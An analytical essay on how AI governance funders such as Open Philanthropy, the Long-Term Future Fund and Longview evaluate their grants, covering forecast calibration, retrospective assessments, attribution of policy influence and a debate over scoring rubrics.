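Other forecasts showed signs of milder overconfidence. Events that investigators gave a 0–10% chance, with an average of 6%, happened 12% of the time. When a reader raised the issue, Prieto fitted a straight line to the ten groups of forecasts. A slope of 1 would mean perfect calibration, and a lower slope would suggest overconfidence. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.77 to 0.996, which suggests overconfidence but only just excludes perfect calibration.

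Nearly half of the predictions had a horizon of two years or less, and only 13% looked four or more years ahead. The longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the others, possibly because investigators avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. Accuracy didn't seem to improve over the years, although improving it was one reason for making predictions.

### How far to trust the scores

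The investigator who made a prediction usually scored it too, because they were the grantee's main contact. They could have unintentionally chosen easy questions or scored ambiguous ones in their own favor. The modest overall score suggests they didn't choose very easy questions, but generous scoring is harder to rule out. If it was common, the true score was worse than 0.217.

Open Philanthropy was experimenting with having other people suggest predictions. Prieto expected this to be hard to expand because outsiders would need confidential information and a lot of context, and might annoy grantees when collecting the results.

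The 743 scored predictions were also not a random sample. Another 487 were overdue, mostly because staff were waiting for a possible renewal, and investigators had marked 115 as "not assessed". Nobody knows how those 602 would have scored. The average for all predictions due would be 0.254, slightly worse than always saying 50%, if they had averaged 0.30, and 0.187 if they had averaged 0.15.

Only 2% of the predictions were about bad outcomes, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether investigators can foresee harm, which matters a great deal in AI governance.

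Every prediction also counts equally towards the average, however important it is. An investigator could score well by forecasting hires and publications accurately while being wrong about whether the policy would help. Prieto reported that some colleagues saw little value in the exercise because it was too disconnected from decisions, and suggested that investigators might spend less time on individual grants and more on broad strategic questions. For the think tank, one such question would be whether companies report incidents honestly when the law requires it. The answer would affect every grant for a reporting rule.

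Prieto gave no separate score for AI governance. Three-quarters of the focus areas scored below 0.25, the score someone would get by always saying 50%. The rest did no better than that, but Prieto didn't say which they were. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that Open Philanthropy tested different theories of change in AI safety and adapted its strategy to what it learned, but they gave no forecasting results. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient appears to have published newer scores, or any for AI governance alone.

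GiveWell, which mostly supports global health programmes, later reported the same mild overconfidence that Prieto found. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had known results. Likely events happened slightly less often than GiveWell's researchers had predicted, and unlikely ones slightly more often. In the 10–20% group, for instance, the average forecast was 17% and the events happened 25% of the time.

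GiveWell's researchers considered their forecasting score reasonable and thought they had learned more from their mistakes about timing. They and their grantees often underestimated how long things would take. For example, they gave a 60% chance that their April 2023 estimate would show a water treatment programme still meeting a certain standard of cost-effectiveness. When April came, they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so they couldn't score the forecast.

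GiveWell publishes its forecasts on its grant pages, so outsiders can check them too. An AI governance funder could do the same for many of its predictions, such as whether a grantee will publish a draft rule or an agency will adopt it. It might have to keep some private, since a think tank would object if its funder announced a 15% chance that its main project will succeed.

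## What have retrospective assessments found?

Funders keep most of what they learn when renewing grants to themselves, so outsiders depend on the few published assessments. These are mostly favourable. How much weight they deserve depends on who did the assessment, how they chose the grants, what they counted as success, whether they asked what would have happened without the money, and whether they were willing to report failures.

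Four assessments give enough detail to compare. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the outcomes of early Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grants. Longview Philanthropy published one-line results for the grants that its Emerging Challenges Fund made in 2023. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) covers ten years of grants by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, to build expertise in the neighbouring field of cyber policy. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* evaluates the LTFF and Longview as grantmakers and includes little about individual grantees.

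| | Who assessed | Grants examined | What counted as success | Counterfactual | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | An outside researcher | 23 from two LTFF rounds | Achieving the grant's purpose | Touched on in the published examples | Counted, but not named |
| Longview Philanthropy | The funder | All eight from one fund in 2023 | A one-line result | Not mentioned | None |
| Informing Change | Consultants hired by the funder | A programme of 344 grants | A stronger field | Raised, but not settled | General shortcomings |
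| Giving What We Can, on Longview | A charity that had started the fund | Six grants or investigations in detail | Sound reasoning and plausible cost-effectiveness | Whether other funders would have paid | Flaws in the process |

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

Sempere reviewed grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and mostly didn't contact them, partly to find out how much an outsider could learn this way. He judged each grant by whether the grantee had achieved its stated purpose or had done something similarly valuable after changing plans.

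| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes had also succeeded, the share of successful grants would be 74%. These six averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so the grants he knew least about tended to be larger. At first he was inclined to count a grant as a failure if he found no results, but he stopped assuming this after he followed up on some grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A similar search would be even less reliable for policy work, since a private briefing for an official wouldn't show up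 on Google.

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He also chose not to publish most of his individual assessments, because a wrong verdict could hurt the person it was about and even a correct one might punish someone for taking a sensible risk. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. The public version has only the totals and two examples.

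Neither example is about governance, and he gave no separate figures for it. The April 2019 round included Shahar Avin's research on role-playing exercises and the workshop on AI governance careers, but the public version doesn't show whether or how he rated them. He said that grants for conferences and workshops generally delivered what they had promised. For the careers workshop, this would mean that the event took place, but it wouldn't show whether anybody got a job in AI governance as a result.

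In one of the two examples, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at under 10 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents if Miles's other funding was included. He rated the grant more successful than expected. But he thought its value probably depended on whether viewers became researchers or donors, or changed society in some broader way, and he couldn't tell whether they had. Counting a policy paper's downloads would likewise not show what its readers went on to do.

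Applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. That supports the weight funders give to track record, although the sample is small and experienced people may also be better at producing results that are easy to see.

People drew different conclusions from the overall numbers. The evaluator put the success rate at 30 to 40%, somewhat below what his table gives. His first instinct was that this was disappointing, though he accepted that it might be right for a fund that takes risks. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another noticed that six grants had beaten expectations and six had fallen short, and took this as a sign that the managers' expectations were about right.

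The categories can't settle this argument because they don't measure how large a grant's impact was. A video series that doubles its audience and a project that changes a national law could both be "more successful than expected". The table would look the same if one grant had produced 99% of the value. A funder that relies on a few very successful grants most needs to know how good the best one was, and an assessor needs a category for extraordinary results to show that.

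### The review the fund did not publish

The fund's managers later tried to commission a better assessment. In June 2024, *Review of Past Grants* criticised EA Funds for publishing reports on its payouts but not on their outcomes. Its main example was a $100,000 grant in July 2022 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of designing an AI that lets people switch it off. The reviewer found no visible result from the grant and listed other disappointments, including independent researchers who had yet to publish a paper.

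A manager of the LTFF replied that the fund ought to publish more retrospective evaluation. It had already commissioned some but was unhappy with the results. The manager hoped to find a better approach and thought this should probably be a priority for the next six months. The manager listed seven areas as worth evaluating, including AI governance, technical safety and biosecurity.

The manager didn't say who did the commissioned work or what was wrong with it. "Unhappy with the results" most naturally means that the work wasn't good enough, but outsiders can't check this. The fund doesn't appear to have published a replacement before it announced its closure in August 2026.

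In the reply, the manager said that progress reports on "speculative advocacy" grants like the one for the video game had rarely been encouraging, though the fund had made few such grants and the most notable advocacy grants were private. The manager also pointed out that the fund had more money in 2022 and therefore a lower bar for funding, so the same application might have failed later. Judging the 2022 decision by the 2024 bar would be unfair, so an assessment should consider whether the decision was reasonable at the time separately from what the grant achieved.

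The manager asked the reviewer for the list of disappointing grants to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports. The manager thought a large mismatch might mean that the fund should do more to explain why its grants were valuable. It could also mean that grantees' reports to the fund were too positive. Someone with access to both the list and the reports could have found out which was true by checking a dozen grants.

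### What Longview's fund reported

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which gave away more than $3.5 million in all, did tell donors what became of its grants. Longview Philanthropy attached a short result to each of the eight grants from 2023 when it announced its 2024 report, and left the details to the report itself:

| Grantee | Amount | Longview's summary |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $100,000 | Found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI |
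| Harvard University | $110,000 | Investigated language models' beliefs and guardrails |
| Model Evaluation and Threat Research | $220,000 | Automated AI evaluations |
| Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | $20,000 | Protected nuclear decisions from bias |
| Carnegie Endowment | $52,000 | Revealed that escalation risks are highly uncertain |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | $50,000 | Catalysed a plan for germ-killing ultraviolet light |
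| Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | Supplemented research funding |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $100,000 | Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention |

None of the eight is a failure. This fund deliberately chose work that was easy to explain to ordinary donors, and perhaps easier to complete, so the result is less surprising than it would be for a funder that expects many of its projects to fail. The format also makes failure hard to see, because a research project that answers its question but changes nothing can still be said to have "investigated" something. "Supplemented research funding" describes the grant rather than its results, and would be true of almost any grant to a research centre.

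The three AI grants, worth $430,000, all paid for research on AI systems. The grant for automated evaluations is the closest to governance, because regulators and companies need tests of a model's capabilities before they can write rules that depend on those capabilities. Longview didn't say in the announcement whether any regulator or company had used the tests. Its only claim to have influenced a policy concerned biological weapons, and the word it used, "shaped", could refer to anything from a new verification proposal to a side event.

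The projects' costs are also unclear because five of the eight received additional money from Longview's nuclear fund or its partners. Dividing the results by the amounts in the table would therefore overestimate what each dollar achieved.

A year later, the fund made its most interesting governance grants, which supported the six civil society groups invited to help draft the EU's Code of Practice. Longview Philanthropy's announcement of its 2025 report described the new grants by type but gave no results for those six groups. The Code is still a good case for testing how far a policy can be traced to a grant, because other funders' grantees also worked on it.

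### Tracing a policy success

Coefficient has mostly presented its successes in letters and essays. In its November newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) highlighted two essays, one by Berger and Oehlsen on why it funds work on both the benefits and the risks of AI, and one by Berger and Liz Givens, its director of partnerships, on why AI safety needs more philanthropy. Essays like these serve a different purpose from an evaluation, since someone who wants to attract new donors will naturally choose encouraging examples.

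Berger's annual letter describes the training programme MATS as a success. Most of its alumni work in AI safety, but there is no figure for how many would have done so anyway. If, for example, 80 of every 100 alumni work in the field and 50 would have done so without MATS, the programme added 30 people, and crediting it with all 80 would overstate its effect almost threefold. Berger and Oehlsen also praised SB 53, a Californian law, but their reasons for valuing it don't establish even that grantees contributed to it.

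At least one of Open Philanthropy's long-standing grantees has claimed some influence on the Code of Practice. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* lists the Code among the initiatives that drew on its researchers' work and expertise, along with the first authoritative international report on AI risks and several leading companies' safety frameworks. If so, general funding would have paid for papers and advice that informed the people writing the Code and, through them, its text.

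GovAI clearly had funding and produced relevant research, but the evidence that the research influenced the Code is weaker. "Drew on" could mean that a paper supplied an idea nobody else had suggested, or that a drafter cited it to support a clause that was already there. GovAI was also reporting on 2024, and the Code was not finished until July 2025, so a contribution to an early draft may not be in the final version.

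The six groups had already been invited when Longview funded them, so the grants didn't get them into the process. Longview called the grants emergency support, and they may have paid for staff to read the drafts and respond in time. If so, the grants should be compared with a case in which all six groups took part on smaller budgets, or perhaps one in which two dropped out. Other funders might also have supported the groups if Longview hadn't. Giving What We Can warned donors that when the Emerging Challenges Fund supports an organisation, major funders often give it less, which frees their money for something else. In that case, a donation would in effect fund some unrelated project.

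Companies also tried to influence the Code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* describes an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology firms had lobbied the European Commission to weaken the text and had enjoyed structural advantages from early on. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so they are not neutral, but it would be surprising if the companies had not lobbied. Their involvement makes some civil society successes invisible to outsiders. If a group persuades the drafters to keep a safety requirement that companies want removed, the requirement appears in both the old draft and the new one.

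An assessor could still look for influence by comparing drafts with the comments that participants submitted. If one group proposed a deadline for reporting serious incidents, nobody else asked for it, and the next draft contained it in similar words, that would be strong evidence of the group's influence. If 20 other participants had asked for the same deadline, the match would be weak evidence that any one of them had influence, even though the 21 together may have been decisive. The assessor would then need to ask the drafters which comments had changed their minds. The public evidence on the Code supports the claim that philanthropic money helped people take part, but doesn't establish that the money led to any clause.

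The same difficulty applies to the EU AI Act, the law behind the Code. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) credits the fund's grantees with strengthening fundamental rights in the Act. The fund paid €1.8 million to 38 organisations that year, or about €47,000 each, so even a modest share of the credit for a law covering the whole EU would be an impressive return. Fund staff concluded in a later article, *How ready are social and tech justice organisations to test and use*, that the Act "doubtless falls short in many aspects". For example, it lets companies decide for themselves how risky their products are.

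The two statements are consistent, because a law can be disappointing and still be better than it would otherwise have been. But depending on whether they wanted to credit or blame the grantees, reviewers could compare the law with a hypothetical weaker one or with what the grantees had asked for. Only the first comparison measures impact, and it is harder to make because nobody knows what law Parliament would have passed without the grantees.

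European AI & Society Fund (2023) drew much of the evidence for its impact report from reflections its grantees wrote in April of that year, shortly before the European Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act. The fund organised these reflections under its own objectives and indicators. By the time it published the report, staff knew how the vote had gone and took that into account in describing policy outcomes. Grantees are often the only people who know which meetings took place, but they depend on the fund for money, and people who already know an outcome can easily see how their own work might have led to it. A key finding was that the funding had significantly increased the capacity of all the grantees. This is believable, because money pays for staff, but it does not show what the grantees changed with that capacity.

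### How independent evaluators study influence

A funder can reduce these problems by paying someone else to ask the questions. Hewlett did this for its Cyber Initiative, which spent $163.6 million between 2014 and 2023. The initiative closely resembled AI governance funding because it aimed to create a field of experts who could advise governments on a fast-moving technology. Its main think-tank grantees included Carnegie and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both of which Open Philanthropy also funded.

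Informing Change began work in summer 2022. Its consultants read internal documents and earlier studies, used survey data that another firm had collected, and interviewed Hewlett's staff, a sample of grantees, supporting consultants and other funders. They found that the field had become stronger and better connected. Universities had set up programmes combining technology and policy, more students had enrolled, and journalists' reporting on cyber issues had become more substantive. Interviewees disagreed about whether better communication had improved policymakers' understanding.

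The findings on think tanks were more cautious. Hewlett's money had helped create new institutions, whose researchers testified in Congress and sometimes moved into government. But the consultants found it difficult to measure the grantees' contribution to policy, because so much of their contact with policymakers was informal or confidential. Even after ten years, a professional evaluation did not produce an estimate of policy influence, which suggests that small staffs are not the only reason AI funders struggle to produce one.

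The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* asks whether the grants created interest in cyber policy or merely benefited from growing interest, and concludes that they did both. Between 2014 and 2023, almost any programme in the area would have seen more students and more press coverage. Hewlett also commissioned researchers at George Washington University to track media coverage of cyber issues over the course of the initiative. Such a study can show that coverage changed, but crediting the grants would require a comparison, for instance between reporters who attended Hewlett-funded training and similar reporters who didn't. An evaluation of AI governance grants made since 2020 would have to account for an even larger rise in interest.

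Informing Change based much of its assessment on interviews. One grantee said, "To the extent we've done anything, that was all because of Hewlett", and explained that the organisation would not otherwise have entered the field. This is direct testimony about what would have happened without Hewlett. Grantees had less reason than usual to flatter Hewlett because it was about to leave, but it had paid for their work, so their accounts may still be biased in its favour.

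The strength of praise as evidence of impact depends heavily on who gives it. Suppose a grantee would credit a funder 90% of the time if the money had made the difference, and 70% of the time if it hadn't. The grantee's praise would then raise the probability that the money mattered from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. If a congressional aide would credit a think tank 60% of the time when the think tank deserved it and 10% of the time when it didn't, the aide's praise would raise the probability from 50% to 86%. Asking ten more grantees adds less evidence than asking ten independent sources would, because grantees share the same reasons to be generous.

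The consultants' summary lists no officials or lawmakers among the groups they interviewed, although these are the people who would know whether anybody used the research. An earlier evaluation of the initiative's network, from Hewlett Foundation (2018), drew on input from more than 30 people, including six involved in government policymaking and two from the military or intelligence services.

Using an outside evaluator did bring out some criticism. Some interviewees thought that Hewlett's large early grants might have discouraged other funders, who saw no need to join in. The split between technical and policy experts persisted, employers' demand for cyber policy graduates was still low, and the consultants doubted that all of the think tanks had enough money to last without Hewlett. The first point is relevant to AI governance, which also has one dominant funder. If each of Hewlett's $15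 million grants to universities had deterred another foundation from giving $5 million, each grant would have added only $10 million.

The consultants concluded that the field's gains were "a cause for celebration" whether or not the initiative had caused them. But a funder needs to know whether the initiative caused the gains when deciding where to put its next $160 million.

*Contribution analysis* is a more systematic approach. Evaluators write down the theory of change, gather evidence for each step, and look for other explanations of the result. Where support is weak, they revise their account and collect more evidence. RK Evaluation & Strategies' *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* describes a three-person team's study of the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network, a coalition seeking to reform American foreign aid. The team examined the coalition's work from 2008 to 2016 and applied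 contribution analysis to four federal policy outcomes.

For the think tank with the incident-reporting rule, an evaluator might first trace the steps from draft to final rule. Emails could show that an agency received the draft, and comparing the texts could show what it borrowed. The evaluator would then investigate other possible causes, such as a serious accident that had already convinced the agency, or a similar proposal from a larger organisation. If the accident came after the agency had begun work on the draft, it can't explain why the work started. If the agency's lawyers had written most of the rule before they heard of the think tank, the claim that the think tank brought about the rule fails.

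This kind of assessment can establish that a grantee probably contributed, and sometimes that it could not have, but it can't quantify how much difference the grantee made. Two careful evaluators could agree that a think tank contributed to a rule and still disagree about whether the rule had a 10% or an 80% chance of passing without the think tank's work. Evaluators who study only policies that passed will also learn nothing about the grantee's failed campaigns, which cost money too.

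In *outcome harvesting*, evaluators first collect changes that people have noticed, such as a minister adopting a grantee's proposal, and then work backwards to find out whether the grantee played a part, ideally checking with people outside the organisation. This suits advocacy, where the most valuable result may be one that nobody planned, but it misses projects that changed nothing. A funder could correct for this by choosing grants at random and asking about each one, although many of the answers would be uninteresting.

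### Judging the grantmakers

Giving What We Can examined how the LTFF and Longview's public fund make decisions to determine whether to recommend them to donors. This avoided the problem of measuring policy influence. In each case, its researchers requested documents, identified the questions most likely to affect the recommendation, and discussed them with the funder as they went. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

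When assessing Longview, Townsend saw some private information about every grant the fund had made, and partial or full reasoning for six of Longview's grants or investigations. He anonymised the examples he published. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and made later payments depend on the first year's performance. Townsend found no serious gap in the reasoning, but had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the premises.

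The evaluator could test one older grant against results, because Longview had made concrete forecasts and he knew the grantee. Longview's two follow-up documents had not fully checked those forecasts. He checked them using public information and found that the grantee had met or exceeded Longview's expectations. This is the evaluation's most direct evidence that Longview's judgment was good, but it comes from one case. He also noticed that Longview had made only positive points about the people involved.

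The forecasts were optional, and Longview told the evaluator that it checked them only when considering a renewal. If weaker grantees are less likely to be considered for renewal, Longview's record will look better than it should. Longview chose grants using a rough ranking of the available options, without a single measure of benefit or a fixed funding bar. The evaluator accepted its argument that this was reasonable for a funder making relatively few grants.

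He saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined. Judging whether a funder chooses well requires comparing what it funded with what it turned down, and one rejection is too few for that. He also disclosed that Giving What We Can had itself started the fund and asked Longview to manage its grantmaking. The fund and Giving What We Can belonged to the same legal entity at the time. He further disclosed that he and his main colleague on the project lacked deep expertise in much of what the fund supported.

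Giving What We Can recommended both the LTFF and Longview's fund, and split the budget of its own catastrophic-risk fund equally between them. It thought the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic process, but should record its reasons more fully and answer applicants faster. Townsend saw less room for improvement in Longview's process, though he didn't infer that Longview's grants were better. Giving What We Can recommended both funds partly because its researchers knew of no clearly better option, and they had not yet examined Founders Pledge's competing fund.

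Funders could fail this evaluation. In the same year, Giving What We Can declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' charity recommendations because the process behind them didn't sufficiently measure what an extra dollar would achieve. But passing meant only that a funder's decisions looked sensible to a generalist with two weeks of working time, who could easily approve a well-argued grant for a policy that later did harm.

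Giving What We Can also kept its recommendations in place after much of the evidence for them had become dated. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed new reviews of both funds among the next priorities because the last ones dated from 2023. In February 2026, Giving What We Can was still recommending Longview's fund based on the 2023 evaluation. Both funds announced their closure that year. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the old evaluation of the LTFF doesn't apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new full-time managers and a slightly different remit. Giving What We Can was somewhat encouraged that the LTFF's managers chose to hand over about $1 million they could have distributed themselves. It expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there are grants to review.

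## Should funders score grantees against written criteria?

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, argued that AI safety funders should score applicants with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with a stated number of points for each. He was writing as a rejected applicant whose group closed that year for lack of money, and he published the emails he had received. Rejected applicants usually get only an email, whereas Giving What We Can read some of the funders' files before judging them. Green-Lowe sent his criticisms to the five main funders a week before publishing them. He reported that several people corrected factual errors, but that nothing they said changed his main argument.

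### Who paid for the Center

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass binding AI safety laws. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block a release if the audit fell short. The Center was a *501(c)(4)*, named after a section of the US tax code. Such groups can make lobbying their main activity and endorse candidates, but their donors get no tax deduction and many foundations can't give to them. An ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), can do only limited lobbying.

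In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $288,000 from Jaan Tallinn for the Center and $1.62 million for another 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Borderlon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Policy and the similarly named Center for AI Safety drew funding from organisations such as Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, but didn't establish which organisation funded which group.

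According to Green-Lowe, several donors wrote six-figure cheques in 2024 after a half-hour video call. He needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. By January 2025 he had a team of ten, which cost at least $1.6 million a year. Then funding fell by more than half, and in May the Center for AI Policy had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly five weeks. Its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, described staff spending their "last normal week" finishing projects, including an estimate of what the model bill would cost to implement.

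### What the funders told him

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. It praised the Center's policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than it had first thought. But it concluded that the Center's counterfactual impact did not meet its "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, for which donors' money was scarce. It also doubted the Center's "political aptitudes" and noted that several other advocacy groups were now doing great work. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes a post saying that Open Philanthropy did make large grants to another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, for both its 501(c)(4) and its charitable work.

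Longview told the Center that its work was good, but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. The LTFF sent a form letter in March 2024 saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Macroscopic wrote briefly that it had consulted its advisers and decided against a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund passed on anonymous comments from its recommenders and allowed one round of follow-up questions. Some recommenders thought other groups had done more to cause policy changes that wouldn't have happened otherwise, but they didn't name the changes. Another recommender had mentioned a surplus of strong US policy groups, and the list of grants is consistent with that. In 2025 the fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which promotes state laws.

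A former colleague of Green-Lowe's later gave a less flattering explanation for the Center's loss of funding. The colleague said the Center had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable roles and lacked technical expertise. Its staff had also disagreed about direction, and two founding members had left early. People familiar with the funders told the colleague that such problems were the main reason the funding stopped. If the funders did think so, there is barely a hint of it in the emails Green-Lowe published. He needed to know about the criticism to dispute it or act on it.

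Other applicants had similar complaints. Apart Research, an AI safety group, said publicly that it had missed the chance to respond to Open Philanthropy's uncertainties about its work. Green-Lowe spoke to a senior director at the Brookings Institution who had negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks about a communications project before being turned down without a detailed explanation.

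### Can funders learn without a rubric?

Green-Lowe's first premise is that AI governance funders get very little feedback. A funder of malaria programmes can count cases and gradually learn which of its grantmakers choose well, but a funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has no comparable measure. Grantmakers there who rely on unwritten judgment therefore can't tell when that judgment is bad.

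One reader objected that a funder could track an advocacy campaign's progress in much more detail than Green-Lowe had suggested. Green-Lowe agreed that he had overstated his point, but still thought that measuring progress would take deliberate effort because the field has no agreed measure equivalent to the number of malaria cases.

Coefficient's staff believe they learn from results. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, they point to hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and more than a decade of watching the results. They also have private information about grantees. A recruitment post will naturally make an employer's experience sound impressive, and Open Philanthropy's own study found no clear improvement in its forecasts over the years. But private information could matter a great deal. For example, three congressional aides might tell a funder that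 a group's briefings are useless, which the group itself may never hear.

Scarce feedback is a problem for rubrics too. Someone has to set the weights, such as how many meetings count as much as one change to a bill. If results are too rare to correct a grantmaker's intuition, they are also too rare to correct those weights. A rubric would still make a funder more consistent and give outsiders something specific to criticise, but nobody could tell from the rubric alone whether the funder was right.

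### Who does the judging

The second premise concerns the grantmakers' backgrounds. Green-Lowe went through public profiles of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, leaving out the last fund's anonymous recommenders. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted the borderline cases as half an expert each and the ten as 15% each:

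1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5 political experts

Using the same method, he arrived at the equivalent of 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every political expert. He had separately estimated that the field employed three researchers for every advocate, and suspected that grantmakers were funding people like themselves.

The ratio depends heavily on the five borderline cases, some of which were jobs that Longview had yet to fill. It ranges from 2.2 if all five count as political experts to 8.6 if they all count as researchers. Researchers outnumber political experts either way, but this doesn't show that the staff's backgrounds caused the funding pattern. A funder that had good reasons to prefer research would also hire people who understood research. Advocacy carries a greater risk of harm, for instance by making AI safety a partisan issue, and that could justify holding it to a higher standard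 regardless of the staff's backgrounds.

Most funders also ask outsiders for advice. Green-Lowe replied that many of these advisers were quite junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who had recently moved to Washington. He also pointed out that a grantmaker who ignores an adviser doesn't have to record why. In April 2025, shortly after deciding not to fund the Center, Open Philanthropy hired someone Green-Lowe considered a real political expert.

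He found no one on the AI teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation, although a colleague on Longview's nuclear programme had done so for a decade. This may be because, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, it is hard to get hired without a strong combination of AI safety knowledge and professional experience. Expertise in another relevant area can make up for a weaker safety background. A funder that insists on AI safety knowledge will mostly hire from the small community that has it, and those people will tend to know the grant applicants.

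### Points and Goodhart's law

Green-Lowe had seen rubrics work during five years at a firm that ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the firm couldn't count, and the firm averaged their ratings and published the results. Applicants could largely work out whether they would keep their funding.

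Green-Lowe argued that AI governance grantees need the same information. Nobody had told him how many meetings, media mentions or changes to bills Open Philanthropy expected for the roughly $2 million that the Center cost. He said that if he had known in 2023, he might have turned the job down or run the Center differently. Coefficient Giving applies its six published criteria "holistically", with no stated weights. Green-Lowe could match Open Philanthropy's email to at most three of them, and found nothing in it about strategic judgment, risk management or scale.

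One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that published targets would invite abuse. This concern reflects *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people are rewarded for meeting it. If meetings earn points, a group can arrange hundreds of them with junior aides who have no influence over AI policy. Green-Lowe proposed adding points for the quality of meetings, and continuing to add criteria until cheating becomes harder than doing the work. He compared this to restaurant inspections, which lead to clean dishes even when a restaurant washes them to satisfy the inspector.

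The comparison works for apartments because a homeless person who gets one is no longer homeless. A meeting with a congressional aide is only a means to an end, and an inspector can't examine it afterwards. Only the advocate and the aide know how well it went, but the advocate wants a high score and the aide may be too polite to criticize the meeting.

Some LTFF managers rejected the idea for a different reason. One told Green-Lowe that he didn't think any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and that the LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles. The first claim is hard to defend, since Green-Lowe found several foundations that publish rubrics. One of them, Ability Central, gives applicants five times as many points for having people with disabilities in their leadership as for showing that their project is needed. Green-Lowe disagreed with those weights, and could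 do so only because the foundation had written them down.

The second claim is more persuasive. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund compares itself to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, and wants to back niche policy proposals that will probably have no effect but might influence a national government. A shared rubric could give all such proposals a mediocre score. To avoid this, Green-Lowe suggested that each grantmaker could publish separate criteria, and that anyone could overrule a score by explaining why it was misleading. With those exceptions, his proposal is fairly modest, since it would mainly oblige funders to write down their reasons.

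Even an optional checklist can irritate evaluators. In 2026 the S-process organisers added an AI tool that suggested improvements to evaluators' notes, using a checklist of seven features that had made earlier notes useful. The checklist was optional, but one organiser could see how an evaluator might have mistaken it for the required way to judge proposals. Oliver Habryka planned to drop the rubric from Lightcone Commons to give evaluators more freedom.

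Green-Lowe also wanted funders to estimate the "micro-dooms" each project would avert, and thought even a rough order of magnitude would be better than no estimate. But a funder can use a rubric to give a group seven out of ten for its lobbying record without knowing how much lobbying reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the difficulty of estimating micro-dooms is a poor reason to reject rubrics.

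### A trial score for the Center

The Center's own figures are detailed enough to try scoring it against written criteria. Green-Lowe reports 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff. Three offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. He says three of the ten team members each have at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. The table scores this record out of 100 under two invented sets of rules.

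| | Generous rule | Points | Strict rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings (up to 30) | 1 point per 10 meetings | 30 | 1 point per 20 meetings | 20 |
| Legislative edits (up to 40) | 10 points per accepted edit | 30 | 10 points per edit that becomes law | 0 |
| Staff experience (up to 30) | 10 points per person with a decade on the Hill | 30 | 30 points × the share of staff with a decade on the Hill | 9 |
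| **Total** | | **90** | | **29** |

Both sets of rules are defensible. The strict set gives credit only for edits that change the law, which is what the funder ultimately wants. The generous set allows for how little Congress passed in those years, which was largely outside the Center's control. When a funder writes its rubric matters about as much as what it includes, because a funder that had not committed to either set before seeing the application could choose the generous one if it liked the Center and the strict one if it didn't.

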